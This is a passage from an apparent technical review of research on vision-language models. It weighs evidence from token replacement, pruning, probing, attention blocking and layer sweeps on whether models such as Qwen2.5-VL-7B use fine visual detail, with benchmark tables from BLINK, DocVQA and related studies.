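| Equally many alive tokens as dead ones, at random | 50.1 | 48.5 | 34.3 |

Deleting the dead tokens did no harm and helped the model locate objects. Deleting roughly half of the alive tokens (last row) is more relevant to coarse content. The average score fell by only 2.6 points, although the score for locating objects fell by 5.5.

However, the alive tokens that remain can each contain several details that the language model can use, at least when the image contains little else. Fan and colleagues drew objects and pieces of text small enough to fit in a single patch. A model that recognised six of the objects also gave the right colour and number for five of them, and models could read a word as long as "Jack" from one patch.

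The most direct evidence for the coarse reading comes from the same set of pictures. One showed a digit 9 surrounded by green, and the model said the digit was green. It gave the same answer after Fan and colleagues recoloured the digit blue, but when they changed the surrounding colour, the answer changed with it. The model was plainly answering from the general colour of the region rather than the colour of the digit. This is one example with a tiny digit, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

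The finding about dead tokens doesn't apply to the models with the best-known centroid results. Fan and colleagues looked for the same repetitive cluster in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL and found it in none of them, so dead tokens of this kind can't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses so little. Paruchuri and colleagues checked a related possibility by refitting that model's centroid bank without the shortest 5 percent of vectors, without the longest 1 percent, and without both groups. The visual loss stayed between 0.3 and 2.3 points.

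### Pruning in current models

Researchers often cite the results of pruning (deleting visual tokens) as evidence that models need little visual detail. Early methods, such as FastV in 2024, were mostly tested on older models like LLaVA-1.5, which had many empty tokens. Current models have fewer empty tokens, and the question is how much pruning they tolerate.

In *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pruned visual tokens in Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters and tested the models on eleven benchmarks. Their method keeps tokens that seem relevant to the question, then adds some from neglected parts of the image. With 20 percent of the tokens, the models kept about 94 percent of their original accuracy on average. The models needed about 40 percent of the tokens to keep 97 percent.

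The average again covers very different tasks. With 20 percent of the tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model's score fell from 87.3 to 86.9 on POPE, in line with what Lan and colleagues found for random deletion. On AI2D, which asks about diagrams, its score fell from 74.3 to 65.6.

Some of that loss comes from choosing the wrong tokens. Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, estimated how much by searching for a good subset of tokens for each image. The search took about half an hour of computing per image on a high-end processor. For each image, a stronger model wrote about 34 practice questions with answers. Starting with no visual tokens, the search repeatedly added the token that most raised the probability of the right answers to a sample of those questions. Cho and colleagues then tested the subset on separate benchmark questions.

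Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B came much closer to their full accuracy with at most 30 percent of the tokens than they did with the existing pruning methods the researchers compared. The improvement was especially large for documents, charts and diagrams. Results from existing pruning methods can therefore overstate how many tokens a model needs.

But the Qwen3-VL models may tolerate heavy token deletion while still depending on the detail inside the tokens. Huang and colleagues kept about 94 percent of accuracy after deleting four fifths of the tokens, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B keep only 78 or 79 percent of their BLINK accuracy under centroid replacement. The benchmarks differ, though, and unfamiliar vectors may cause part of the loss under replacement.

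Shrinking the image tests the coarse-content explanation more directly, because it removes fine detail everywhere. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) reports that reducing the resolution beat many advanced token-compression methods on several widely used benchmarks. Many benchmark questions can evidently still be answered from a blurrier image. The paper treats this as a fault in the benchmarks and uses shrunken images to filter out the easy questions, which is sensible if the aim is to compare compression methods.

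### Why sufficient content may not be the only content used

These experiments are good evidence that coarse visual content is enough to answer many questions, but they don't support the further claim that the intact model ignores finer detail.

Suppose a model decides whether a bus is red or blue by adding up evidence and answers "red" if the total is positive. For a red bus, the centroids contribute +1 and the residuals +2.

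| Visual tokens | From centroids | From residuals | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, red bus | +1 | +2 | +3 | Red |
| Full replacement | +1 | 0 | +1 | Red |
| Same centroids, residuals from a blue bus | +1 | −2 | −1 | Blue |

Full replacement doesn't change the answer, so accuracy doesn't drop. Yet most of the evidence came from the residuals, and replacing them with the residuals of a blue bus changes the answer to match. This model therefore relies on fine detail, but only removing that detail would not reveal it.

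The removal test fails here because the coarse and fine evidence agree. They usually agree in ordinary photographs, since a bus whose centroids suggest red is usually red. A test set full of such cases will show a small drop in accuracy whether or not the model uses the residuals. The drop grows only when the two kinds of evidence disagree, as when the intact model correctly identifies a blue bus but the altered model gets it wrong because the bus has centroids more typical of red ones. A small drop on BLINK therefore means that such conflicts were rare, or that the intact model already got them wrong.

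The second possibility could apply to many questions, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets about 31 percent of the BLINK questions wrong with every residual in place. It misses more than half of the forensic questions, whose evidence may well be fine traces left by an image generator.

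## The case that visual detail is encoded but left unused

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets a forensic question wrong, its visual tokens may lack the evidence, or they may contain evidence that the language model fails to use. The claim that models leave detail unused is mainly about questions they get wrong, so it could be true even if coarse content is enough for the questions the same model gets right on the same benchmark.

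### Comparing encoders with full models

Researchers look for unused detail by answering the test questions directly from a model's vectors and comparing the score with the model's own. *Vision language models are blind* (2024), an early example, describes models that often couldn't tell whether two circles overlap, although simple classifiers trained on the vision encoder's output could extract the information needed.

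In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision encoders with full multimodal models on six tasks. They used four models that combine different vision encoders with the same language model. In the matching tasks, one image has a reference dot and a second image has four lettered dots, one of which marks the corresponding point. To score the encoder, the researchers took its vector at each dot and chose the lettered dot whose vector was most similar to the reference dot's. Only the depth task required training an extra network. The full model answered the same questions in words, once with the images and once with a blank image. The table shows averages over the four models.

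| Task | Encoder (%) | Full model (%) | Full model, blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same physical point | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Matching parts by function | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Relative depth | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Art style | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Finding the odd 3D object out | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

The full models score 15 to 45 points below their own encoders. On four of the six tasks, they do about as well or slightly better when given a blank image.

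Fu and colleagues then looked for the stage where the models fail. On four tasks they repeated the vector comparison inside the projector and the language model. It worked about as well as at the encoder, although on some tasks it got much worse in the last layer. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped little. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. In the matching tasks it also increased attention to the lettered dots, so the original models may have failed partly because they attended too little to the dots.

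Other models lose the information at different stages. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compares probes with text answers on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects. For InstructBLIP, a probe scores 98.0 percent on the encoder's output and 95.0 percent on the language model's response states, but the text answers score 70.0 percent. For BLIP-2, the probe's score drops to 57.6 percent by the response states. The paper also finds that vision encoders capture the arrangement of objects poorly, so some spatial errors probably involve no unused detail.

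### Points, shapes and faces with and without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *VLMs Need Words* that the gap arises because models match things by naming them. If the reference point is a bicycle pedal, the model looks for "pedal" in the second image. This fails for the joint between two tubes of the frame, which has no common name.

They tested this with three kinds of material, always with one reference and four options, so chance is 25 percent:

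- The keypoints come from SPair-71k, a set of image pairs with matching points marked on objects and animals. The researchers sorted the points by hand, which gave 11,362 questions about points with familiar names and 11,792 about points without.
- The shapes are either ten common ones, such as stars and circles, or random squiggles.
- The faces belong either to celebrities or to people who don't exist. An image generator made four pictures of each person, and a celebrity counted as known if the tested model could name him in at least one.

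For direct answers, the researchers started the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", so that it had to give a letter next. For step-by-step answers, they let it reason in text first. Their representation probe took the visual tokens around each marked point and chose the option whose tokens were most similar to the reference's. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Material | Direct (%) | Step by step (%) | Probe (%) | Probe's lead over the better answer (points) |
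|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named keypoints | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Unnamed keypoints | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 | 29.0 |
| Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 7.6 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

Reasoning in text lowers the squiggle score by 19.4 points. Written descriptions can mislead a model. In one answer about keypoints, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B described the reference point as the top of a car's rear window, gave two of the four options the same description, and picked one of them. One of those two was actually at the bottom of the window.

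The probe also does worse on unnamed material, so part of the difference comes from less distinct vectors. This could explain nearly all of the difference for faces, where going from known to unknown lowers the better answer by 19.5 points and the probe by 18.7. The drops are 42.8 and 13.9 points for squiggles, and 17.4 and 7.0 for keypoints. The evidence that missing names matter is therefore good for shapes, fair for keypoints and weak for faces.

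The pattern also has exceptions. InternVL3.5-2B, which barely beats chance when it answers keypoint questions directly, has a larger gap on named keypoints (22.8 points) than on unnamed ones (17.4). On matching paintings by artist, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0 percent when answering step by step about painters it could recognise, compared with 68.2 percent for the same kind of probe. For painters it couldn't recognise, its best answers scored 47.8 percent and the best probe 51.8 percent. The painting results give little sign of unused detail, although a better probe might find some.

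### Finding names inside the visual tokens

If models match by name, the names should appear somewhere in the visual tokens. Shahgir and colleagues looked for them with the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from an intermediate layer by the matrix the model normally applies after its last layer. This gives a score for every vocabulary entry, and the highest-scoring entry roughly indicates what the state represents.

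In Gemma3-12B, a visual token on a star gives unrelated words such as "and" until about layer 30. Words such as "triangle" and "pointed" then appear, followed by "star" at about layer 34 and later "five". A token on one of the squiggles gives "legs".

To measure this over many images, the researchers collected the set of top words for each object and computed the Jaccard distance between every two objects in the same image:

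$$D(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one object gives {star, pointed, black} and another gives {circle, round, black}, they share one of five distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.8. From layer 4 on, distances were consistently larger for common shapes and known faces than for squiggles and unknown faces in both Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

This fits the naming explanation but doesn't show that the model answers by using the names. It also suggests a possible link between the two claims about detail. A name is a coarse summary of what is in the image, and centroid replacement may well preserve it. A model that matches a pedal to a pedal by name could then lose its residuals and still answer correctly, because it never used the finer shape information in them.

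### Teaching names and teaching comparison

For a more direct test, Shahgir and colleagues taught two small models invented names for the squiggles. They trained the models on single images with questions such as "What is this shape called?", so the training included no matching across two images. They then gave the models the original matching task.

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B (%) | Gemma3-4B (%) |
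|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names, such as "John" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary objects, such as "brick" | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every set of names improved matching, which is good evidence that names cause the improvement. But the training also raised the probe's accuracy, so it made the vectors for different squiggles more distinct as well as giving the model a new way to use them. With ordinary names, Qwen3-VL-2B scored above the 74.2 percent that the probe had reached before training, so a probe's score is not an upper limit on what the model can learn to do.

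The researchers also trained the same two models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles of medium complexity. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 98.7 percent on new squiggles of the same complexity. Its accuracy on small mazes, a kind of shape it had never trained on, rose from 28.6 to 90.5 percent. It can't have learned names for those mazes, so it must have learned some way of comparing shapes directly. The logit lens results support this, because accuracy was higher than after training on ordinary names even though the distances between objects' words were smaller.

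The improvement carried over unevenly to other material. Accuracy rose more on unknown faces (19.3 points) than on known ones (12.7), as expected if visual comparison had improved. But it rose less on unnamed keypoints (5.7 points) than on named ones (15.7), so some of the training's benefit may have come from practice with the task format, such as finding the lettered points and reporting a letter.

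### Information a probe can recover but the model can't use

A probe can succeed where a model fails because its task is easier. In both matching studies, the researchers gave the probe the positions of the reference and the four options. The model has to find those markers in the image, compare the right tokens through attention, and connect the result to a letter. The probe also does the comparison itself, so its success shows only that the model encodes the information needed to work out the answer. The vectors for the reference and option C may be nearly identical even if no vector in the model represents that C matches.

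The common shapes help separate these possibilities. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 99.7 percent of them right with the same layout and markers, so it can find the markers and report a letter. Its trouble with squiggles more likely comes from comparing them. There is no such control for the models that Fu and colleagues tested, several of which score at or below chance.

Shahgir and colleagues also report the probe's accuracy at its best layer, which favours the probe. Chance explains little of this advantage on the keypoints. With 11,792 questions, the standard error is about 0.45 points, so the highest score among 36 equally good layers would be only about 1 point too high. The larger problem is that the model may not be able to use the information at that layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information useful for outlining objects builds up over the first two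 thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. If the best layer for comparing shapes comes late, the model has few layers left in which to use the information.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to estimate how many errors involve unused evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material and shape of objects in photographs. One probe used the logit lens to check whether the right word, such as "yellow", outranked its competitors at the object's position. A second checked whether the model had located the object. Both probes found evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

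Because probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let $p$ be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence, and $p_{\text{noise}}$ the share after adding noise to the object. The share of errors with unused evidence is then at least

$$1 - \frac{p}{p_{\text{noise}}}$$

which gives 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. The bound assumes that the probes come up empty at least as often when the evidence is really missing as when the object is noisy. This could be false. A probe might find "yellow" in the token for a banana because the model associates bananas with yellow, even if the token contains nothing about this banana's colour.

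The researchers then increased the attention that text tokens pay to the object, without retraining the model. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probes had found evidence, and 12 percent of the others. The difference is better evidence of unused visual detail than the probe scores alone, because the model itself produced the right answer. But about three quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also found that models often attend to the right region while answering wrongly, and that highlighting the region improves accuracy in several model families.

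Contrastive decoding, which doesn't change the visual tokens, gives similar evidence on BLINK. Paruchuri and colleagues found that, at one fixed setting, it corrected 75 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors and made 50 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on forensic detection and 8.9 on visual similarity, so the model probably had some visual evidence on those tasks that its normal answers didn't reflect. But the same setting lowered average accuracy for three of the seven models.

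### Replacing the states where probes succeed

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, combined probes with an intervention to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They drew simple diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about them. The model named a node's colour correctly 95.5 percent of the time and its shape 78.4 percent. It scored 53.9 percent on the direction of an arrow and 55.9 percent on whether a two-step path connects two nodes, where chance is 50 percent.

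The researchers trained linear classifiers, or probes, to recover each property from the hidden state at a single position. At first, a probe for the colour of node A would output whatever colour appeared in the patch at its position, whether or not that patch belonged to node A. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was "not present".

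They then took every position where the probe beat chance and replaced its hidden state with the average over all images and positions. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions. The table shows how much lower accuracy was after the targeted replacement than after the random one, at three layers of the language model.

| Property | Layer 0 (points) | Layer 18 (points) | Layer 35 (points) |
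|---|---|---|---|
| Node shape | 52.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Arrow colour | 28.8 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Solid or dashed arrow | 9.1 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Arrow direction | 0.5 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Two-step path | 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

The model clearly uses information at the targeted positions to identify node shapes and arrow colours. The experiment doesn't isolate the signal that the probe found, because the average vector erases everything at a position. For direction and paths, we can conclude almost nothing from the small differences, because the model was already performing close to chance, as Yoshida and colleagues point out.

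The evidence that arrow direction is encoded is also fairly weak. The researchers counted any accuracy above 50 percent as success and reported the best position in each layer. With 200 test images per layout, the standard error at one position is about 3.5 points, so the best of many positions could be several points above chance by luck. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a stricter test, which retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and checks whether the real score exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones. Applying this test to the best position in each layer would account for the luck involved in selecting the highest score.

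### Predictions for centroid replacement

If a model leaves detail unused, full replacement should lower a probe's accuracy much more than the model's. The squiggles would make a good test, since Qwen3-VL-8B gets 57.1 percent right and the probe gets 86.1 percent. If replacement at some layer lowered the probe to 30 percent but left the model at 57, the residuals would have contained shape information that the model wasn't using from that layer on. If the model also fell to about 30 percent, it had probably been using the residuals, though not as well as the probe. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

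Training that teaches visual comparison should also make replacement reduce performance more, because the model would start to use detail it had ignored. None of these studies tested this either. The Qwen3-VL models' large performance losses under visual replacement fit the prediction, but the models that Paruchuri and colleagues compared differ in more than their training.

An experimenter could test this properly with existing materials by measuring the visual cost for Qwen3-VL-2B before and after training on squiggle matching, fitting a new centroid bank each time because training moves the vectors. Squiggles would make poor test questions because the untrained model scores 29 percent on them, so its visual cost must be near zero and almost any successful training would raise it. Unknown faces would be better, since the model starts at 41.1 percent and reaches 60.4 percent after the squiggle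 training, but the experimenter should still compare visual costs as a share of accuracy above chance. A model trained only on names would be a useful comparison, because its accuracy can rise without it learning to compare shapes directly.

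## The case that detail is used before the tested layer or on other tasks

Replacing the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at layer 16 does not remove information that the text tokens copied from them in earlier layers. BLINK answers are also just single letters, whereas people use these models to read invoices, describe scenes and locate objects. So the model could depend heavily on fine detail and still lose only 1.4 points in this test.

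### Replacement at other layers

Paruchuri and colleagues repeated full visual replacement at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 256 centroids and the same 771 BLINK questions. The last column compares each loss with the 27.3 points the model scores above chance.

| Point of replacement | Visual cost (points) | Share of accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder output | 22 | 81% |
| Projector output | 21 | 77% |
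| Layer 0 | 24 | 88% |
| Layer 4 | 23 | 84% |
| Layer 8 | 22 | 81% |
| Layer 12 | 21 | 77% |
| Layer 16 | 2 | 7% |
| Layer 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Layer 24 | 0 | 0% |

The performance drop from visual replacement hardly changes up to layer 12 and has almost disappeared by layer 16. If the main experiment had used layer 12, visual replacement would have removed about three quarters of this model's margin above chance. Using layer 12 would also have changed the comparison with text. Text replacement at layer 12 lowers performance by 27.2 points, which is 19 times the visual drop at layer 16 but only 1.3 times the visual drop at layer 12.

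Paruchuri and colleagues call the sweep exploratory. It covers one model, and its centroid banks were built from different numbers of photographs, 300 for the encoder and projector and 2,000 for layer 16. The prompts weren't fully matched either. A poorer bank could somewhat increase the early performance losses, though it is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points. The sweep also has no measurements between layers 12 and 16, so the loss could shrink at a single layer or over several.

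The large performance losses from early replacement don't show that the text tokens need fine detail at those layers. Visual tokens also use information from one another, so the model may use detail at layer 4 to form coarser content by layer 16. For example, the thin lines of a bicycle's spokes could become a general "bicycle wheel" signal, which a centroid at layer 16 might preserve after the lines themselves stop mattering. Early replacement also leaves more layers in which unfamiliar vectors can disrupt processing.

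### Copied detail or simpler vectors

There are two main explanations for the fall between layers 12 and 16. The text tokens may have already copied what they need from the image by layer 16, so changes to the visual tokens come too late. Alternatively, the text tokens may still need the image after layer 16, but the visual vectors have by then become simple enough for 256 centroids to capture what matters. Paruchuri and colleagues favour the second explanation, describing the visual states as becoming "centroid-summarizable".

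Deleting the visual tokens at layer 16 could help distinguish the two explanations. Deletion should do little harm if the text tokens have already copied the detail, but much more harm than replacement if they still get image information from the centroids. Both explanations could be partly true, since the text tokens might have copied the answer to a counting question by that layer but not the answer to a question about depth.

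An experimenter can also check directly whether the vectors become simpler. The share of their variation that the centroids miss at layer $\ell$ is

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i^\ell - \mu^\ell(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i^\ell - \bar{x}^\ell \rVert^2}$$

where $\mu^\ell(x_i)$ is the centroid nearest to vector $x_i^\ell$ and $\bar{x}^\ell$ is the average of all the vectors. K-means already computes the numerator, so this costs almost nothing. A sharp fall in $\rho_\ell$ between layers 12 and 16 would support the summarising explanation. It wouldn't settle the matter, because the small part that the centroids miss could be the part that a question is about.

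### When text tokens read the image

Researchers can block attention to find out when a model uses its image. They zero the attention weights from chosen positions to the visual tokens, at all layers or only some, and test what the model can still do.

Kaduri and colleagues did this with InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model. They asked it to describe 80 photographs, then had another language model compare the objects in each description with those in the original one. A score of 1 means the two lists match, but noise in the comparison limits the score to about 0.8 in practice.

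| Attention blocked | Score |
|---|---|
| From the generated words to the image, at all layers | 0.4 |
| From the prompt to the image, at all layers | 0 |
| From either or both, at all layers except 20 to 40 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

Access to the image during layers 20 to 40 was therefore nearly enough. Blocking attention after layer 40 also made hardly any difference. In a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the proportional range would be layers 7 to 14, so most of the image information would already be extracted by layer 16. This fits the copying explanation, assuming that the two models extract image information at similar relative depths.

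When the generated tokens couldn't attend to the image, the model could use only the image information already in the prompt's tokens. Its descriptions kept the main subject but omitted smaller details or got them wrong. One mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel under it, and another described a man's white military cap as black.

Kaduri and colleagues also kept only the tokens of the prompt "describe the image" and used them to answer yes/no questions from MME, a general benchmark. Accuracy fell from 86.7 to 46.7 percent on colour and from 81.7 to 46.7 percent on counting. Guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy fell less on artworks, from 86.9 to 72.5 percent. When they also kept the 5 percent of visual tokens that had received the most attention, accuracy was 80.0 percent on colour and 85.0 percent on counting.

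The text tokens in this experiment held the gist of the image and little of its detail, which seems to be evidence against copying. But the prompt was generic, and its tokens had finished taking information from the image before the model received any question about colour. In BLINK, the question comes straight after the image, so the question's tokens can select the detail needed to answer it. The experiment doesn't show how much detail they would copy in that case.

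A pruning experiment also places much of the activity near the middle of the model. In *SwiftVLM*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) first ran LLaVA-1.5-7B normally and recorded which 20 percent of the visual tokens received the most attention from the last text token at each layer. They then reran the model once with each layer's selection, keeping all visual tokens in the first two layers and only the selected ones from layer 3 on. Accuracy was consistently highest with the selection from around layer 15 of 32, so the model's attention evidently picks out the relevant parts of the image fairly well by then. Some tokens that ranked in the bottom half by attention in early layers were in the top tenth in later ones.

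This shows which layers the model uses to find the relevant regions, but the model may continue to extract information from those regions in later layers. *SwiftVLM* also leaves each selected token intact, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the model uses the fine detail within a token.

Evidence from Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself suggests that the layers at which it uses visual information depend on the task. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that swapped or dropped visual tokens at different layers, using pairs of images for testing particular visual skills, and measured how often the results changed. The rate of change peaked around layer 12 for counting (87.4 percent), at layer 18 for locating objects (100 percent) and at layer 22 for reading text (92.8 percent). For recognising objects, the effect peaked early but extended across almost all layers.

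Replacement at layer 16 would come after the peak for counting but before the peaks for locating objects and reading text. If the copying explanation is right, a separate layer sweep for each BLINK task should show the accuracy loss from replacement falling at an earlier layer for counting than for tasks that depend on location. The peak at layer 18 also suggests that copying can't explain everything. The model may still use the visual tokens to locate objects after layer 16, but the coarse map that survives replacement may be enough to do so.

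### Different routes for different questions

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) traces two routes from the image to the answer. In the direct route, information passes from the visual tokens straight to the final position. In the text-mediated route, it passes first to the question tokens and then to the final position.

Their main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B. To see which route it normally uses, they ran it on two images that called for different answers to the same question, then replaced the text tokens' hidden states for one image with those for the other. If the answer changed to fit the second image, the model was relying on what the text tokens had copied. If it stayed the same, the model was relying on the visual tokens. They also blocked attention along each route and measured the loss in accuracy. These are the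 results for photographs:

| Question | Answers that followed the replaced text tokens (%) | Cost of blocking the direct route (points) | Cost of blocking text tokens from the image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 3.3 | −1.4 | 2.7 |
| How are two objects arranged? | 91.4 | 1.5 | 34.9 |
| Where in the image is the object? | 89.9 | −3.6 | 18.3 |

When the task was to identify how two objects were arranged, the information moved into the text tokens in the middle layers, and later changes to the visual tokens had no effect on the answer. Coarsening the visual tokens after that point would therefore cause almost no drop in performance, even if the model had already used fine detail. When the task was to recognise an object, the visual tokens continued to determine the answer until late in the model.

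Listing the allowed answers in the prompt also changed the route. Text tokens then influenced object recognition at several layers, which they hadn't done when the question was open. BLINK lists its options, so its format may make copying more likely. Rephrasing a question without changing the task or answer format didn't change the route.

The first row of the table also shows that removal tests in general can miss a route the model normally uses. The model normally recognises objects by the direct route, but blocking it did no harm because the text tokens also held the information. In a further test, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise but replaced its text tokens' hidden states with those computed for the real photograph. The model still recognised the object 81.9 percent of the time.

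Centroid replacement might make the model use such a spare copy. A small drop in performance at layer 16 would then show that the model can answer without the visual residuals from that layer on, even though it normally uses them. The copying explanation therefore has a weaker form, that the text tokens hold enough detail to answer, and a stronger form, that the model normally answers from that copy. Attention blocking alone can support only the weaker form.

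### Removing the image partway through

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) used a method closer to the deletion test. It let LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models process BLINK images up to a chosen layer, then removed every visual token and ran the remaining layers on text alone. Earlier removal did more harm. Multiple-choice answers that needed a single token suffered less than those that had to reproduce the full text of an option, and image descriptions came close to the original only when the visual tokens remained until late layers.

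The multiple-choice results support the copying explanation, because the models could often still choose an option after losing the image. But accuracy improved gradually as Ghosh and colleagues deleted the image at later layers. If copying alone explained the layer sweep, deletion should show the same abrupt change between layers 12 and 16 that replacement does. The gradual curve suggests that something besides copying contributes to the steep fall under replacement.

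Comparing deletion and replacement directly at layer 12 would help separate the effect of the centroids from the effect of missing information. If deletion lowered the score by 10 points and replacement lowered it by 21, the centroids themselves would have to be causing the extra 11-point drop, since deletion removes even more information than replacement does.

Ghosh and colleagues also found little sign that visual vectors become simpler in the middle of the model. They measured the vectors' effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the shares of the vectors' total squared length along their principal directions, the effective rank is

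$$r = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

This measure equals 1 if every vector lies along the same line, and 100 if the vectors spread evenly over 100 directions. For visual tokens, it levelled off after a short adjustment in the early layers, while for text tokens it kept changing. The researchers then inserted visual tokens from earlier layers into later ones, and the resulting image descriptions had almost the same meaning as the originals.

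If vectors from layer 12 can replace vectors from layer 16, it would be a little surprising if 256 centroids summarised only the layer 16 vectors well. However, two descriptions can have nearly the same meaning but differ in the kind of detail that BLINK tests. Effective rank is also a broad measure that could stay constant while the vectors form tighter clusters.

Copying probably explains more of the fall than simplification does, at least for questions with listed options. Results from attention blocking, pruning and deletion suggest that much of the necessary reading happens by the middle of the model. But the evidence is too weak to rule out that simpler vectors also contribute substantially, especially since most of it comes from other models.

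### Reading documents

Paruchuri and colleagues also tried full replacement on 300 questions from DocVQA, which asks for specific text from scanned documents, such as a date or an invoice total. The usual score, ANLS, gives partial credit for near misses. If it takes $d$ single-character edits to turn the model's answer into the correct one, and the longer of the two has $m$ characters, the score for that question is

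$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - d/m & \text{if } d/m < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer of "$1,284.50" scores 0.89 when the correct answer is "$1,234.50". Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 0.945 with its visual tokens intact and 0.06 when they were replaced at layer 16. The model therefore lost nearly all of its ability to answer these questions, while the same replacement lowered its BLINK score by only 1.4 points.

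Text replacement lowered the score to 0.00, but this doesn't mean that the model needed the visual detail less. Paruchuri and colleagues also checked whether the correct text appeared anywhere in the output. Visual replacement lowered this second score by 90 percentage points, and text replacement lowered it by 71. Since scores must lie between 0 and 100 percent, between 19 and 29 percent of the outputs must still have contained the correct answer after text replacement, compared with at most 10 percent after visual replacement. The model could apparently still copy out some of the page without a usable question, but it could barely read the page without the visual residuals.

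The result also indicates that the model probably reads most of the text from its visual tokens after layer 16, which is consistent with the peak at layer 22 in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*. The researchers replaced vectors only at layer 16, so the question's tokens and every newly generated token could still draw on intact visual tokens in earlier layers, but this was far from enough to preserve document reading. Some of the loss may have occurred because the replacement vectors were unfamiliar to the model, but to account for the result, they would have to disrupt document reading far more than they disrupt BLINK.

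Reading text differs from choosing among options in several ways:

- **The answer contains more information.** A choice among four options takes 2 bits. A string of ten characters, each with 40 possibilities, takes about 53.
- **A centroid can't identify much text.** There are 1,296 possible pairs of letters and digits, ignoring case, but only 256 centroids. If a visual token covers two characters, its centroid can't distinguish all the pairs. The bank also comes from everyday photographs, which contain little dense print.
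- **The model has to return to the image.** It can settle on an option once, but it writes a long answer one token at a time and may need a different part of the page for each.
- **Listed options supply candidates.** A blurred "1,2_4.50" is enough to choose between "1,234.50" and "890.00", but not enough to write the total.

On 1,000 yes/no questions from MME, by contrast, visual replacement left the same model's balanced accuracy almost unchanged, at 85.7 percent before and 85.8 percent after. The claim that visual residuals are largely redundant at layer 16 is too broad even for this model, because they matter a great deal when it has to read a document.

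Models are also sensitive to the early loss of visual tokens when they have to locate objects. Qian and colleagues tested FastV, which discards visual tokens at an early layer, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With 192 of the 576 tokens left, the model kept 96 percent of its original performance on general questions but only 40 percent on locating a described object. Their method, which re-evaluates tokens at layers 3, 11 and 15 before discarding them for good, kept 99 percent on general questions and 87 percent on locating objects.

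Longer reasoning doesn't seem to compensate for losing the image early. Ghosh and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B write a summary, a description of the image and some reasoning before answering. Removing the visual tokens early changed the description most and the summary least. Under severe removal, the models did better when they answered without writing these first, presumably because they needed the image more often in longer answers.

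Training can reverse some of this loss. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the shortened models to imitate the full ones, and the models' image descriptions recovered well unless the cut came very early. The recovery was much smaller on ChartQA, where answers are often exact values from a chart.

### Relative depth

The position of layer 16 may also explain part of the split between models, since it comes earliest, relative to total depth, in the three that lose the most on BLINK. The table groups the seven models from the main BLINK experiment by number of language-model layers.

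| Layers | Models | Position of layer 16 | Mean visual cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44% | 13.8 |
| 32 | InternVL2.5-8B, Idefics3-8B | 50% | −1.2 |
| 28 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OV-7B | 57% | 3.3 |

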